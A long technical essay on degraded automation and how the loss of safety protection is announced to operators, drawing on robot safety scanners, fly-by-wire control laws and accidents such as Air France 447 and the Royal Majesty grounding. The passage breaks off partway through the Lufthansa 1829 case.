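Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction by a German research institute, works through the example of a robot arm that shares a workbench with people. A laser scanner watches the floor around it. The robot needs a guarantee that nobody can reach it within a certain time, and the faster it moves, the longer it takes to stop and the more time it needs. The scanner's guarantee depends on its settings:

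t = (S − 1600 t₀ − Z − C) / 1600.

S is the depth of the monitored zone in millimetres, 1,600 mm/s is the assumed speed of a person, and t₀ is the scanner's response time. Z covers measurement tolerances and reflections, and C covers an arm that reaches over the beam.

Suppose the zone is 2,500 mm deep, Z is 100 mm and the beam is 300 mm above the floor, which makes C 1,080 mm. If the scanner takes 40 ms per scan, needs two scans to confirm a person and takes 35 ms for processing, its response time is 115 ms, and it can guarantee 0.71 seconds. If it needs 16 scans, for instance because dust causes false alarms, its response time is 675 ms, and it can guarantee only 0.15 seconds. A robot that takes 0.6 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.1 seconds from its slowest speed may run at full speed in the first case but must slow down in the second. Network delays between the two machines reduce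 the guarantee further.

This scheme treats an unknown input as false, so if the scanner stops reporting, the robot loses the guarantee instead of continuing to rely on the last one. The same approach would suit the braking car. Schneider et al. list sensor failure, restricted vision and changes in road friction among the things that make it hard to certify cooperating machines in advance without accepting poor performance. A camera's certificate could guarantee a range of 150 m in clear air and 40 m in fog, and the driving software's certificate could set a speed limit for each. However, the scheme can only choose among levels that engineers have already analysed, and somebody has to verify the test that distinguishes clear air from fog.

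### What the proofs assume

Every guarantee above needs an error bound, which comes largely from the fault detector. Suppose a car compares the distances from its radar and its camera and rejects the data only if they differ by more than 5 m. As long as one sensor is right, the other can be wrong by up to 5 m without detection, so the speed limit has to allow for that error. With a 40 m view, this lowers the limit from 17.7 to 16.4 m/s. A threshold of 10 m would cause fewer needless reversions but lower the limit to 15.0 m/s. If fog causes the same error in both sensors, the comparison provides no bound.

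A margin can't cover a gross fault. On Qantas 72, the angle-of-attack error was larger than the whole permitted band. The controller has to detect errors of that size and reject their source.

The proofs also assume that the model of the machine is right. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, a car that obeys the speed limit for a 40 m view needs 61 m to stop. It would hit an obstacle 40 m away at 11 m/s, even with all its sensors working.

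The simple controller and the monitor have to keep working when the complex controller fails. If all three share a processor, a processor crash stops them all. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. According to Sha, engineers must verify, among other things, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller always runs on time.

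Researchers in 2026 are still trying to enlarge the recoverable set without losing the proof of safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews the available switching rules. Rules that engineers calculate in advance need little computing power, but they are only as accurate as the certificates behind them and become overcautious when those certificates are restrictive. Other designs check each proposed sequence of commands during operation and fall back on a stored safe one if the check doesn't finish in time. According to Zheng and colleagues, designers of automated vehicles can usually give formal guarantees for how the vehicles handle physical hazards, but they still rely mainly on testing for scenes unlike anything the system was built for.

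## How the loss of protection is announced

After a reversion, the pilot or other operator needs to know six things:

- that something has changed
- which protection has gone, because that determines which habits are now dangerous
- why it has gone, because the cause determines which instruments they can still trust
- what the new limits are
- what to do
- how long they have to do it

The cause of a step-down can matter as much as the resulting mode. According to SKYbrary, either a single elevator fault or a single air data fault can put an A330 into alternate 1, the mildest reduced law. The crew can still rely on all their airspeed readings after an elevator fault, but have to work out which ones are sound after an air data fault.

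### Lights, sounds, words and symbols

Cockpit alerts have three grades. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example by a light and a chime. Both the US rule, 14 CFR 25.1322 (FAA, 2022), and its European counterpart, CS 25.1322, use this scheme. EASA publishes the European rule with guidance in *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

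Pilots can hear an alert while looking elsewhere, but sound can convey little information at a time. EASA advises playing one aural alert at a time and letting a more urgent one interrupt if waiting would delay the crew's response. Some dangers, such as nearby terrain, leave no time to look up the meaning of a general alarm, so they have their own voice or tone and their own visual alert in front of each pilot.

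Text carries more detail but takes time to read. The US guidance collected in DOT (2013) gives a message three elements: the system, the part or location, and the fault, as in "hydraulics, left, low". The message is meant to lead the crew to the right checklist. This format suits a failed pump better than a reversion, where the failed part may be a probe but the pilot most needs to know about the protection that depended on it.

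Each pilot's primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude, marks the mode with symbols that stay in view as long as it lasts. These help only pilots who remember what the normal symbols look like. Vibration is the hardest cue to miss, and many airliners have a stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column when the wing is close to a stall.

### What Airbus and Boeing crews see

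When an A330 drops into alternate law, a chime sounds, an amber light comes on, and the central screen shows "ALTN LAW (PROT LOST)" with a speed limit below it. On the primary flight display, pairs of short green lines normally mark the pitch and bank angles at which the protections act. Amber crosses replace the lines for any protection that is lost. On the speed scale, a red and black strip replaces the marks for angle-of-attack protection and shows the speed at which the stall warning will sound. The computers need valid air data to place this strip, so it can be missing when the airspeed data has failed.

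The stall warning that replaces the lost protection is a synthetic voice repeating "stall". Crews should hardly ever hear it in normal law, because the protection acts first. Alternate law also removes the automatic application of full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high, and the message does not list that loss separately. The message also does not distinguish alternate 1 from alternate 2, although moving the stick sideways has a different effect in each.

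On the Boeing 777, the amber message "FLIGHT CONTROL MODE" indicates secondary mode, and "PRI FLIGHT COMPUTERS" indicates direct mode. A beeper sounds with either message, and the accompanying checklist gives the details. The loss of protection is hard to feel, because pilots are unlikely to notice that the controls no longer get heavier near a limit until they reach it.

| What the crew needs to know | A330, alternate law | Boeing 777, secondary mode |
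|---|---|---|
| Something has changed | Chime, light, message | Beeper, light, message |
| Which protection has gone | "PROT LOST" and amber crosses, but no full list | In the checklist |
| Why | Separate fault messages, if any | Separate fault messages, if any |
| New limits | Speed limit, and stall-warning speed if air data is valid | In the checklist, and stick-shaker speed if air data is valid |
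| What to do | Keep to the speed limit and follow the procedures for other faults | In the checklist |
| How long there is | Not shown | Not shown |

The Airbus display shows more clearly which protection has been lost. Neither manufacturer's display states the most important consequence in plain words. On an Airbus, pulling the stick fully back can now stall the aircraft, and the pilot has to work that out from "PROT LOST", perhaps while reading several other messages, as on Air France 447.

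A plain instruction doesn't guarantee a response either. On the XL Airways flight, "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" was displayed while the pilots were also dealing with a stall warning and an aircraft rolling from side to side.

### What the rules require

The US design rules for large airliners are in part 25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, and the European rules are in CS-25. The two use the same paragraph numbers and most of the same wording on alerts.

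The oldest relevant rule is section 25.672 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems*, which dates from 1970. It applies when a manufacturer relies on a stability system or another automatic system to show that the aircraft handles acceptably. Any failure that could be unsafe if the pilot didn't know about it must trigger a warning "clearly distinguishable to the pilot under expected flight conditions without requiring his attention". The warning must not move the controls. After any single failure, the aircraft must still meet the handling rules within a practical range of speeds, altitudes and loads. The manufacturer must describe this range in the flight manual, but the rule doesn't require the new limits to appear on a screen when the failure happens.

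FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added paragraph 25.671(f), which took effect on 26 September 2024. It requires "appropriate flightcrew alerting" whenever an aircraft enters a mode that "significantly changes or degrades" its normal handling or operational characteristics. The European rule, EASA's *CS 25.671 General*, has the same wording. Before 2024 the FAA imposed the requirement through special conditions for particular aircraft, such as those in the Federal Register (2014). The paragraph applies to manufacturers seeking approval for new designs, so it doesn't require airlines to change the displays of aircraft already in service.

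FAA's *AC 25.671-1*, the guidance that goes with the rule, calls for an alert if losing a protection significantly degrades the handling or operation of the aircraft, so much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. It also lets designers show the current mode in some way other than a conventional alert. Under EASA's looser guidance, an alert "may be required" if the modes, or the changes between them, are not intuitive. A manufacturer would probably find it hard to justify hiding the complete loss of angle-of-attack protection under either text, but a partial loss, or a move from one reduced law to another, is more debatable. For structural strength, the FAA sets a numerical threshold, requiring that the crew get an indication of any failure that leaves the aircraft with a safety factor below 1.25.

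The alerting rule, 25.1322, requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do, if anything. It covers three or four of the six items, depending on how much counts as identifying the condition, and doesn't mention the time available. It also requires the system to remove an alert when the condition ends. This is sensible for an overheating pump, but when an alert depends on doubtful sensors, a condition that has ended can look the same as one the aircraft can no longer measure.

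Under EASA's guidance on this rule, the failure of one sensor among several may need no alert. The A330's computers work this way, rejecting a faulty angle-of-attack source without a message. The crew avoids an alert it could do nothing about, but doesn't learn that the computers are comparing one fewer source. Under the same guidance, manufacturers should also check whether a single failure could disable both a function and its alert. The frozen vanes on the XL Airways flight had much the same effect.

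Paragraph 25.1302 requires equipment that the crew uses to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene. In its guidance, printed with the rule in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA explains that a qualified crew should know what the system is doing and why, and warns that mode changes which crews don't understand or expect have contributed to accidents. The guidance on system behaviour, however, excludes systems that need little or no human interaction, and gives fly-by-wire as an example. Fly-by-wire fits that description in normal law, but it starts to need more from the pilot when it reverts.

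The rules for autopilots are more explicit. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329* requires that the crew have an indication of the current mode, including transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication.

The rules let the designer choose the wording, the symbols, the grade of the alert within the definitions, and how much of the cause to explain. The guidance addresses time most directly in the delays it tells manufacturers to assume after a flight control failure. Manufacturers should allow at least one second for a pilot to recognise that something is wrong. Above 1,000 feet, they add one second for the reaction if the pilot is flying by hand, or three if the autopilot is on, plus the time needed to operate any disconnect switch. In cruise on autopilot, the minimum is therefore about four seconds. These delays cover a pilot's first corrective action after a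 clear cue and do not estimate how long it takes to understand a new control law.

### Mode awareness

Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. Without it, an operator can make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Investigators thought this was a likely explanation for the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times steeper.

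In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods explained why mode errors become more likely as systems grow more capable. An older device changed mode only when someone moved a switch, so the operator could remember its state. A modern cockpit system can also change mode when it reaches a target altitude, when a protection acts, or when the other pilot enters something, so pilots have to keep track of changes they didn't make.

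In an earlier study, Sarter and Woods (1994) observed 20 airline pilots using the automation of a Boeing 737 in a simulator. The pilots handled routine tasks well but struggled mostly in unusual situations under time pressure. Sensor faults are also hardest to deal with in those conditions.

With Charles Billings, they later described how automation surprises arise. In these cases, the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without a recent command from the crew, when the crew has an incomplete understanding of it, and when its feedback is weak. A reversion after a sensor fault always meets the first condition, and it often meets the second because crews rarely see the reduced laws. The display's designer has most control over the third.

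### Norman's argument and China Airlines 006

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) that accidents blamed on too much automation often come from too little feedback. A copilot who takes over the flying usually talks about it and may mention that the aircraft keeps pulling to one side, whereas an autopilot corrects the pull without reporting it. Norman pointed out that a copilot who flew in silence would cause the same problem.

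His main example was China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. At 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, the outermost engine on the right lost power. Thrust from the left engines swung the nose to the right, and the right wing tended to drop. A pilot flying by hand would have pressed the left rudder pedal. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

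The captain was watching the falling airspeed. When the autopilot could turn the wheel no further, the aircraft began to roll to the right. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, which removed the correction that had been holding the right wing up. The aircraft rolled over in cloud and dived more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes, with loads of around 5 g. The crew recovered below the cloud and landed at San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the upset to the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

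A simple model shows why a slow build-up like this ends abruptly. The pull from the uneven thrust stays roughly constant while the control surfaces lose force as the speed V falls, so the deflection δ needed to balance the pull is

δ = k / V²,

where k depends on the thrust and the aircraft. Suppose that at 250 knots the autopilot already needs 80% of its permitted deflection, and that the aircraft loses one knot per second. The autopilot reaches its limit at about 224 knots, 26 seconds later. An alarm at 90% would give the crew 12 seconds' notice, and an alarm at the limit would give none. A display that showed the deflection throughout would give them the full 26 seconds, and the rising trend as well.

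Norman concluded that operators need continuous feedback about what the automation is doing, presented unobtrusively while things are still normal. More alarms would not provide this, because an alarm sounds only after a quantity crosses a threshold a designer chose in advance. He also described an incident from a NASA collection of pilots' reports, in which a three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one side. The captain saw that the control wheel was tilted to the right while the autopilot flew straight. When he had the autopilot switched off, the aircraft started to roll.

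That incident supports Norman's argument but complicates his main example, because the China Airlines crew had the same cue. Their wheel was turned well to the left, and they didn't act on it. Continuous feedback that is easy to overlook may not be enough when the crew is focused on something else. The FAA takes a similar view in its guidance on flight control failures, which generally doesn't let manufacturers count column or wheel movement alone as the cue by which a pilot recognises a failure.

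Manufacturers still differ on whether the autopilot should move the pilots' controls. According to SKYbrary, the 777's autopilot does, so that the pilots can see and feel what it is doing. On fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft the sidesticks stay still while the autopilot flies, and crews have to follow its actions on their displays.

A display could apply the same idea to sensor faults by showing how well the airspeed probes agree, so that pilots could see a growing difference before the computers reverted. Norman's evidence consists of accidents and incident reports, so it doesn't show how much such a display would help or how much attention it would take from other tasks. The display would miss faults in which sensors agree on a wrong value, as on the XL Airways flight.

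## Air France 447: protections lost, announced and not understood

Investigators could follow the loss of Air France flight 447 almost second by second, because a search team recovered both flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the accident. The A330's computers detected the bad airspeed data within about a second and reverted to alternate 2, which has no angle-of-attack protection. A message about the lost protection appeared, and one of the pilots read it out. Less than a minute later, the crew had flown the aircraft into a stall, which they never recognised. The account below follows the BEA's final report and gives times in UTC.

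### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The aircraft left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots. At about 2:02 the next morning the captain left the cockpit to rest, and the two copilots flew on at 35,000 feet towards a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on the type, and his colleague had 4,479. The pilot flying had wanted to climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed to about Mach 0.8.

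At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and then the automatic thrust disconnected too. The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft eight degrees to the right within two seconds, and he fought the roll with large movements of the stick to both sides. He also pulled back, and the nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds.

At 2:10:16 the other pilot, whose job was to monitor the flight and deal with the fault, said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". The aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. He noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but never enough to stop the climb.

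The speed on the left-hand display recovered at 2:10:36 and showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning started and kept sounding. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with its nose 16 degrees up, then began to fall. The automatic trim, which still works in alternate law, moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed.

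The captain returned at about 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up, and all 228 people on board died.

The loss of airspeed data did not by itself put the aircraft in danger. When BEA simulated about the first 54 seconds without any inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but kept roughly the same pitch and altitude.

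The climb used up the aircraft's speed. Without much spare thrust, an aircraft can only climb this fast by exchanging speed for height. If its speed through the air is v and it gains a height Δh, the new speed is

√(v² − 2gΔh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At Mach 0.8 the aircraft was doing about 237 m/s. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) would cut this to about 196 m/s even without extra drag. The air at 38,000 feet is also about an eighth thinner than at 35,000, so at the same angle of attack the wings would produce only about 60% of the lift. The angle has to rise to make up the difference, which soon uses up the 1.5-degree margin to the stall warning.

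The sensor fault ended soon after the second stall warning began. At about 2:11:06 all three airspeed displays correctly read 185 knots. But the flight control computers had latched into alternate law, so the protection stayed off.

### What the cockpit announced

| Change | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|
| Autopilot off | A red message and an alarm |
| Automatic thrust off, engine power locked | Amber messages and a chime every five seconds |
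| Reversion to alternate law | "PROT LOST" and a maximum speed |
| Computers have rejected the airspeed data | No message |
| Speed at which the aircraft will stall | Nothing, because the mark on the speed scale had gone |
| Angle of attack | Nothing, because the cockpit had no indicator for it |
| Flight directors back in a different mode | A short code on the line that lists the autopilot's modes |
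| Approaching stall | A voice, a cricket sound and a general warning light |

The most useful information missing from the crew's messages was the cause of the failure. The monitor that triggered the reversion exists to detect several blocked probes at once, so the computers had in effect diagnosed the fault. BEA found that several other systems had also identified the source of the problem, but each generated messages only about the consequences for itself. The crew had to infer the airspeed problem from these consequences. The central screen has seven lines for messages, which changed quickly as higher-priority ones arrived.

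A message that named unreliable airspeed would have pointed the crew to a procedure whose first steps pilots are supposed to know by heart: switch off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors, and set a fixed thrust and pitch, about 5 degrees nose-up in cruise. Neither copilot called for the procedure, although both had practised it in a simulator within the previous few months. In that exercise the speeds had disagreed but no messages had appeared on the central screen, so the real event looked quite different.

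The maximum speed in the message may have done harm. It was 330 knots or Mach 0.82, barely above the aircraft's cruising speed, and the message gave no minimum. A pilot with no reliable airspeed reading could conclude that the main danger was flying too fast, and respond by reducing thrust and raising the nose. The pilot flying reduced thrust a few seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Fifty-one seconds into that warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

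Another alert, a tone called the C-chord, competed with the stall warning. It sounds when an aircraft strays from its selected altitude. Between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning 46 seconds later, the C-chord sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for two at most. To silence the tone, a pilot has to press a warning button that was unlit at the time. At 2:10:47 one of the pilots pressed the button beside it, which was lit, and the tone continued. BEA thinks this may have been a reflex or an attempt to stop the noise.

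The monitoring pilot tried to improve his colleague's display by switching it to the third air data unit, but this made it worse because the original unit was about to recover. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one, which the pilot flying was using, for up to 61.

### Guidance bars that came and went

The flight directors, the green bars that guide the pilot's stick movements, need at least two valid sources of air data. On this flight they disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back whenever two readings agreed again for about a second.

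Before the fault, the flight directors had been in a mode that holds the cruise altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they were in a mode that holds a vertical speed, and the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was then climbing. At 2:10:47 the target changed to 1,400 feet per minute. This guidance stayed on the displays until 2:11:40, so for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, the flight director bars indicated a climb that the aircraft could no longer make.

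BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot flying. The recorder did not store their position, so investigators recalculated it and found that he kept the nose close to the bars or slightly above them. The bars would have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same figure as in the stall drill for take-off. He may have recognised this figure and held it. The bars' return may also have made them more believable, because a pilot would expect a system that removes bad guidance to restore only good guidance.

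### A stall warning that needed the lost data

The stall warning needs the angle of attack and, to set its threshold, the Mach number. Both inputs failed on this flight, and each failure silenced the warning when it should have sounded.

The Mach number was the first input to the stall warning to fail. The warning uses the highest of three Mach values because an iced probe reads low, and a low Mach number raises the angle of attack at which it sounds. This precaution works as long as one probe is clear. The warning sounded at 2:10:10 and again at 2:10:13, each time for less than a second, after which all three Mach values were probably too low. BEA calculates that with correct values it would have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded for another two seconds from 2:10:17. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning.

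The angle of attack failed later, when the aircraft was already deep in the stall and all three measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots, the point at which the computers stop accepting the angles. With V as the measured speed, α as the angle of attack and α_w as the threshold, the warning sounds if

V ≥ 60 knots and α > α_w.

A silent stall warning can therefore mean either that the angle of attack is safe or that the computers have stopped measuring it. The rule assumes that a measured speed below 60 knots means a slow aircraft, such as one that is taxiing. But Flight 447's last recorded ground speed was 107 knots and its rate of descent was equal to about 108, so, leaving out the wind, it was moving through the air at about 150 knots. Its forward-facing probes measured only a small part of this speed because the air was coming from so far below.

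In this state the stall warning encouraged the wrong action. When the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, at about 2:12:17, the angle of attack fell, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, the angle readings became valid, and the warning started again. The aircraft was still stalled, since every valid angle reading from then on was at least 35 degrees, but it was closer to recovery. At least twice later, he seems to have responded to the warning by pulling back, which increased the angle, lowered the measured speeds and stopped the warning. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing caused the problem and pulling solved it.

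This reversal doesn't explain how the crew got into the stall, because by then the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds. BEA also thinks it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain came back. But the warning stopped within seconds of his return and then kept starting and stopping. This made it much harder for him to work out what was wrong, since he was the only one who had not seen the climb.

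One remedy would be to latch the stall warning in flight, so that it stops only when a valid angle of attack falls below the threshold. However, if the vanes failed after a genuine warning, it would keep sounding even after the angle had fallen, until the crew found a way to cancel it.

### Whether the pilot flying knew that the aircraft could stall

The monitoring pilot said "alternate law protections", which left it unclear whether the protections were on or off. The pilot flying didn't acknowledge the remark. Amber crosses and a red flag beside the speed scale should also have marked the change on his display, but BEA thinks he may not have fully understood the reversion or what it implied. He may have shared what BEA calls the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

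His inputs fit this explanation. Full thrust and a raised nose would have been safe in normal law and were close to what pilots had practised at low altitude. He asked "I'm in TOGA, right?", meaning the full-thrust setting, as if he expected it to end the warning.

They also fit other explanations. He may have feared an overspeed, trusted the guidance bars, or not taken in the warning at all. The BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload missed alarms that conflicted with what they saw. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, or the heavy shaking that began a few seconds after it, so the recordings can't show which explanation is right. The two copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming.

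To separate this crew's mistakes from weaknesses in the system, the BEA asked whether a different crew would probably have responded in the same way. It concluded that another crew would probably also have been surprised, failed to use the airspeed procedure and not reacted to the first, truncated stall warning. The BEA could also explain the pilot's first sharp pull on the sidestick. When the probes iced over, the displayed altitude dropped by about 300 feet and the instruments showed a descent of about 600 feet per minute, so he may have been correcting a loss of height that had not happened. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling.

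### What the investigators asked for and what changed

BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about flight recorders and search and rescue. Several of those on the cockpit match the gaps described above. BEA recommended that EASA:

- study a dedicated warning to the crew when monitors like the one for blocked probes trigger
- review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low
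- review whether the flight directors should return only after the crew has acted, and make them disappear or give suitable orders during a stall warning
- determine when a dedicated visual stall indication should be mandatory
- evaluate, as the FAA should too, whether to require an angle-of-attack indicator for pilots
- include all the reduced control laws in pilots' training, along with stalls at high altitude and the effects of surprise

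The idea of a warning for unreliable airspeed long predates Air France 447. In February 1996 a Boeing 757 operated by Birgenair crashed off the Dominican Republic after one of its probes became blocked, probably by insects. The captain's display showed 350 knots in the climb, so the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic thrust reduced power. The crew then got overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. The commission of inquiry called for a specific warning of unreliable airspeed. Eight months later another 757, operated by Aeroperu, crashed into the sea off Lima because maintenance staff had left tape over its pressure sensors. BEA notes that many crews, not only at Aeroperu, had never received the information from the first accident, which they should have been given urgently.

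Most of the changes made by July 2012, when BEA published its report, concerned probes and training. Air France had begun replacing its Thales probes with a newer Thales model on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. After the accident, EASA banned the older model on the A330 and A340 and allowed no more than one of the newer ones on each aircraft. Air France fitted Goodrich probes in two of the three positions in August 2009 and in the third by February 2010. This removed the suspect design, but three identical probes can still fail together. EASA also told crews to wait until airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot, and began drafting certification standards that cover ice crystals. Airbus recommended simulator sessions on high-altitude flight in alternate law, and Air France had already introduced its own.

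The list contains no new airspeed message and no change to the flight directors or the 60-knot rule. The newer backup speed display is arguably more useful than a message, and a minority of A330s now have it.

The investigators (BEA) and the regulator (EASA) disagreed about how severe a loss of airspeed data is. During certification it had been classed as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that a crew would steady the aircraft, recognise the fault and follow the procedure. BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Tests with pilots who know the probes are about to fail can show that the aircraft is flyable, but they are poor evidence of how a surprised crew would respond at night.

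### Who was responsible

French investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but Airbus and Air France later stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that a Paris court acquitted both in April 2023 but held them liable under civil law. The court found that the companies had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they then appealed, and in November 2025, near the end of an eight-week second trial, they asked for convictions.

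On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

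The court found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and had failed to properly inform the crews of airlines that flew its aircraft. It convicted Air France of failing to train its pilots for the situation and inform them adequately. It left open whether the pilots had made errors, but held that nobody had prepared them well enough for an "extremely complex failure", and the judge said that they bore no blame. According to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), the accusations against Airbus included a lack of urgency in telling airlines and crews about the faults. The French pilots' union SNPL, which has an interest in the outcome, stresses in *Crash du vol AF447* that the court also recognised failings in how the companies identified the risk and prepared crews for stalls at high altitude.

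Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* contrasts the court's wide chain of causes with an accident report that focused mainly on the pilots. BEA's report is broader than this suggests. Its list of events consists largely of things the crew did or failed to do, but its explanation of them includes the missing airspeed message, the training, and the industry's handling of earlier incidents. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had exchanged much technical information about iced probes and concentrated on replacing them. Because a procedure for lost airspeed existed, they considered the risk under control, and they did not notice that crews were not using it. Air France's pilots had access to information about some of the incidents, but BEA judged that this was not enough to make them treat iced probes as a threat in cruise.

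The two courts differed mainly over whether the crew's response broke the causal link between the companies' faults and the deaths. BEA's findings support both answers. None of the 13 earlier crews it studied had used the procedure either, which suggests a weakness in the system rather than in one crew. But all 13 kept their aircraft under control.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which rules on points of law. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026), its statement on the day of the verdict, that the conviction contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial is possible if the Court of Cassation faults the judgment.

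## Reduced protection that nobody announced, and the case against announcing everything

On Air France 447, the computers rejected the false airspeeds and announced the loss of protection, though not clearly enough. In the three cases below, a controller kept acting on false data, and the people in charge got no effective notice.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable from the ship's GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes later. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one, the ship's heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. At 22:25 the next day, 34 hours into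 the voyage, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

A 17-mile error over that time is an average drift of half a knot. At 14 knots, that much sideways drift changes the ship's path by about two degrees, which nobody on the bridge would feel.

To signal the change, the receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all and showed "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in very small characters on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions off the same receiver every hour to plot on a paper chart, but none of them noticed the letters until after the grounding. The receiver had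 a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark. The autopilot came from another company, whose designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or unchanging positions. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

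A separate alarm sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations had the same compass and speed inputs, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent all the way to the shoal. In earlier GPS dropouts, which generally lasted a few minutes, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had good reason to trust it. The NTSB thinks they had come to rely on this loud backup alarm instead of the small letters that were the primary indication.

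The officers missed other clues. The second officer never saw a buoy he expected but told the master that he had, and he did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The officers normally set it to sound at a depth of 3 metres under the keel, but on this voyage it was set to zero, the setting they used in port to stop it sounding continuously.

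### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb, according to the German accident investigator (BFU, 2015). That angle was normal for the climb, so nothing happened at first. As the aircraft accelerated, the protection's limit, which falls as Mach number rises, dropped below the frozen reading.

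The pilots noticed the protection's marks moving up the speed scale unusually fast. Near 31,000 feet the copilot disconnected the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet.

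While the protection is active, the stick selects an angle of attack between a lower limit, α_prot, when the pilot releases it, and an upper limit, α_max, when the pilot pulls it fully back. The computers lower the nose until the measured angle matches the selected one. A frozen measurement never changes, so the nose keeps dropping unless the pilot selects an angle at least as large as the frozen one. If the selected angle varies evenly with the stick, the pilot has to hold it back by a fraction

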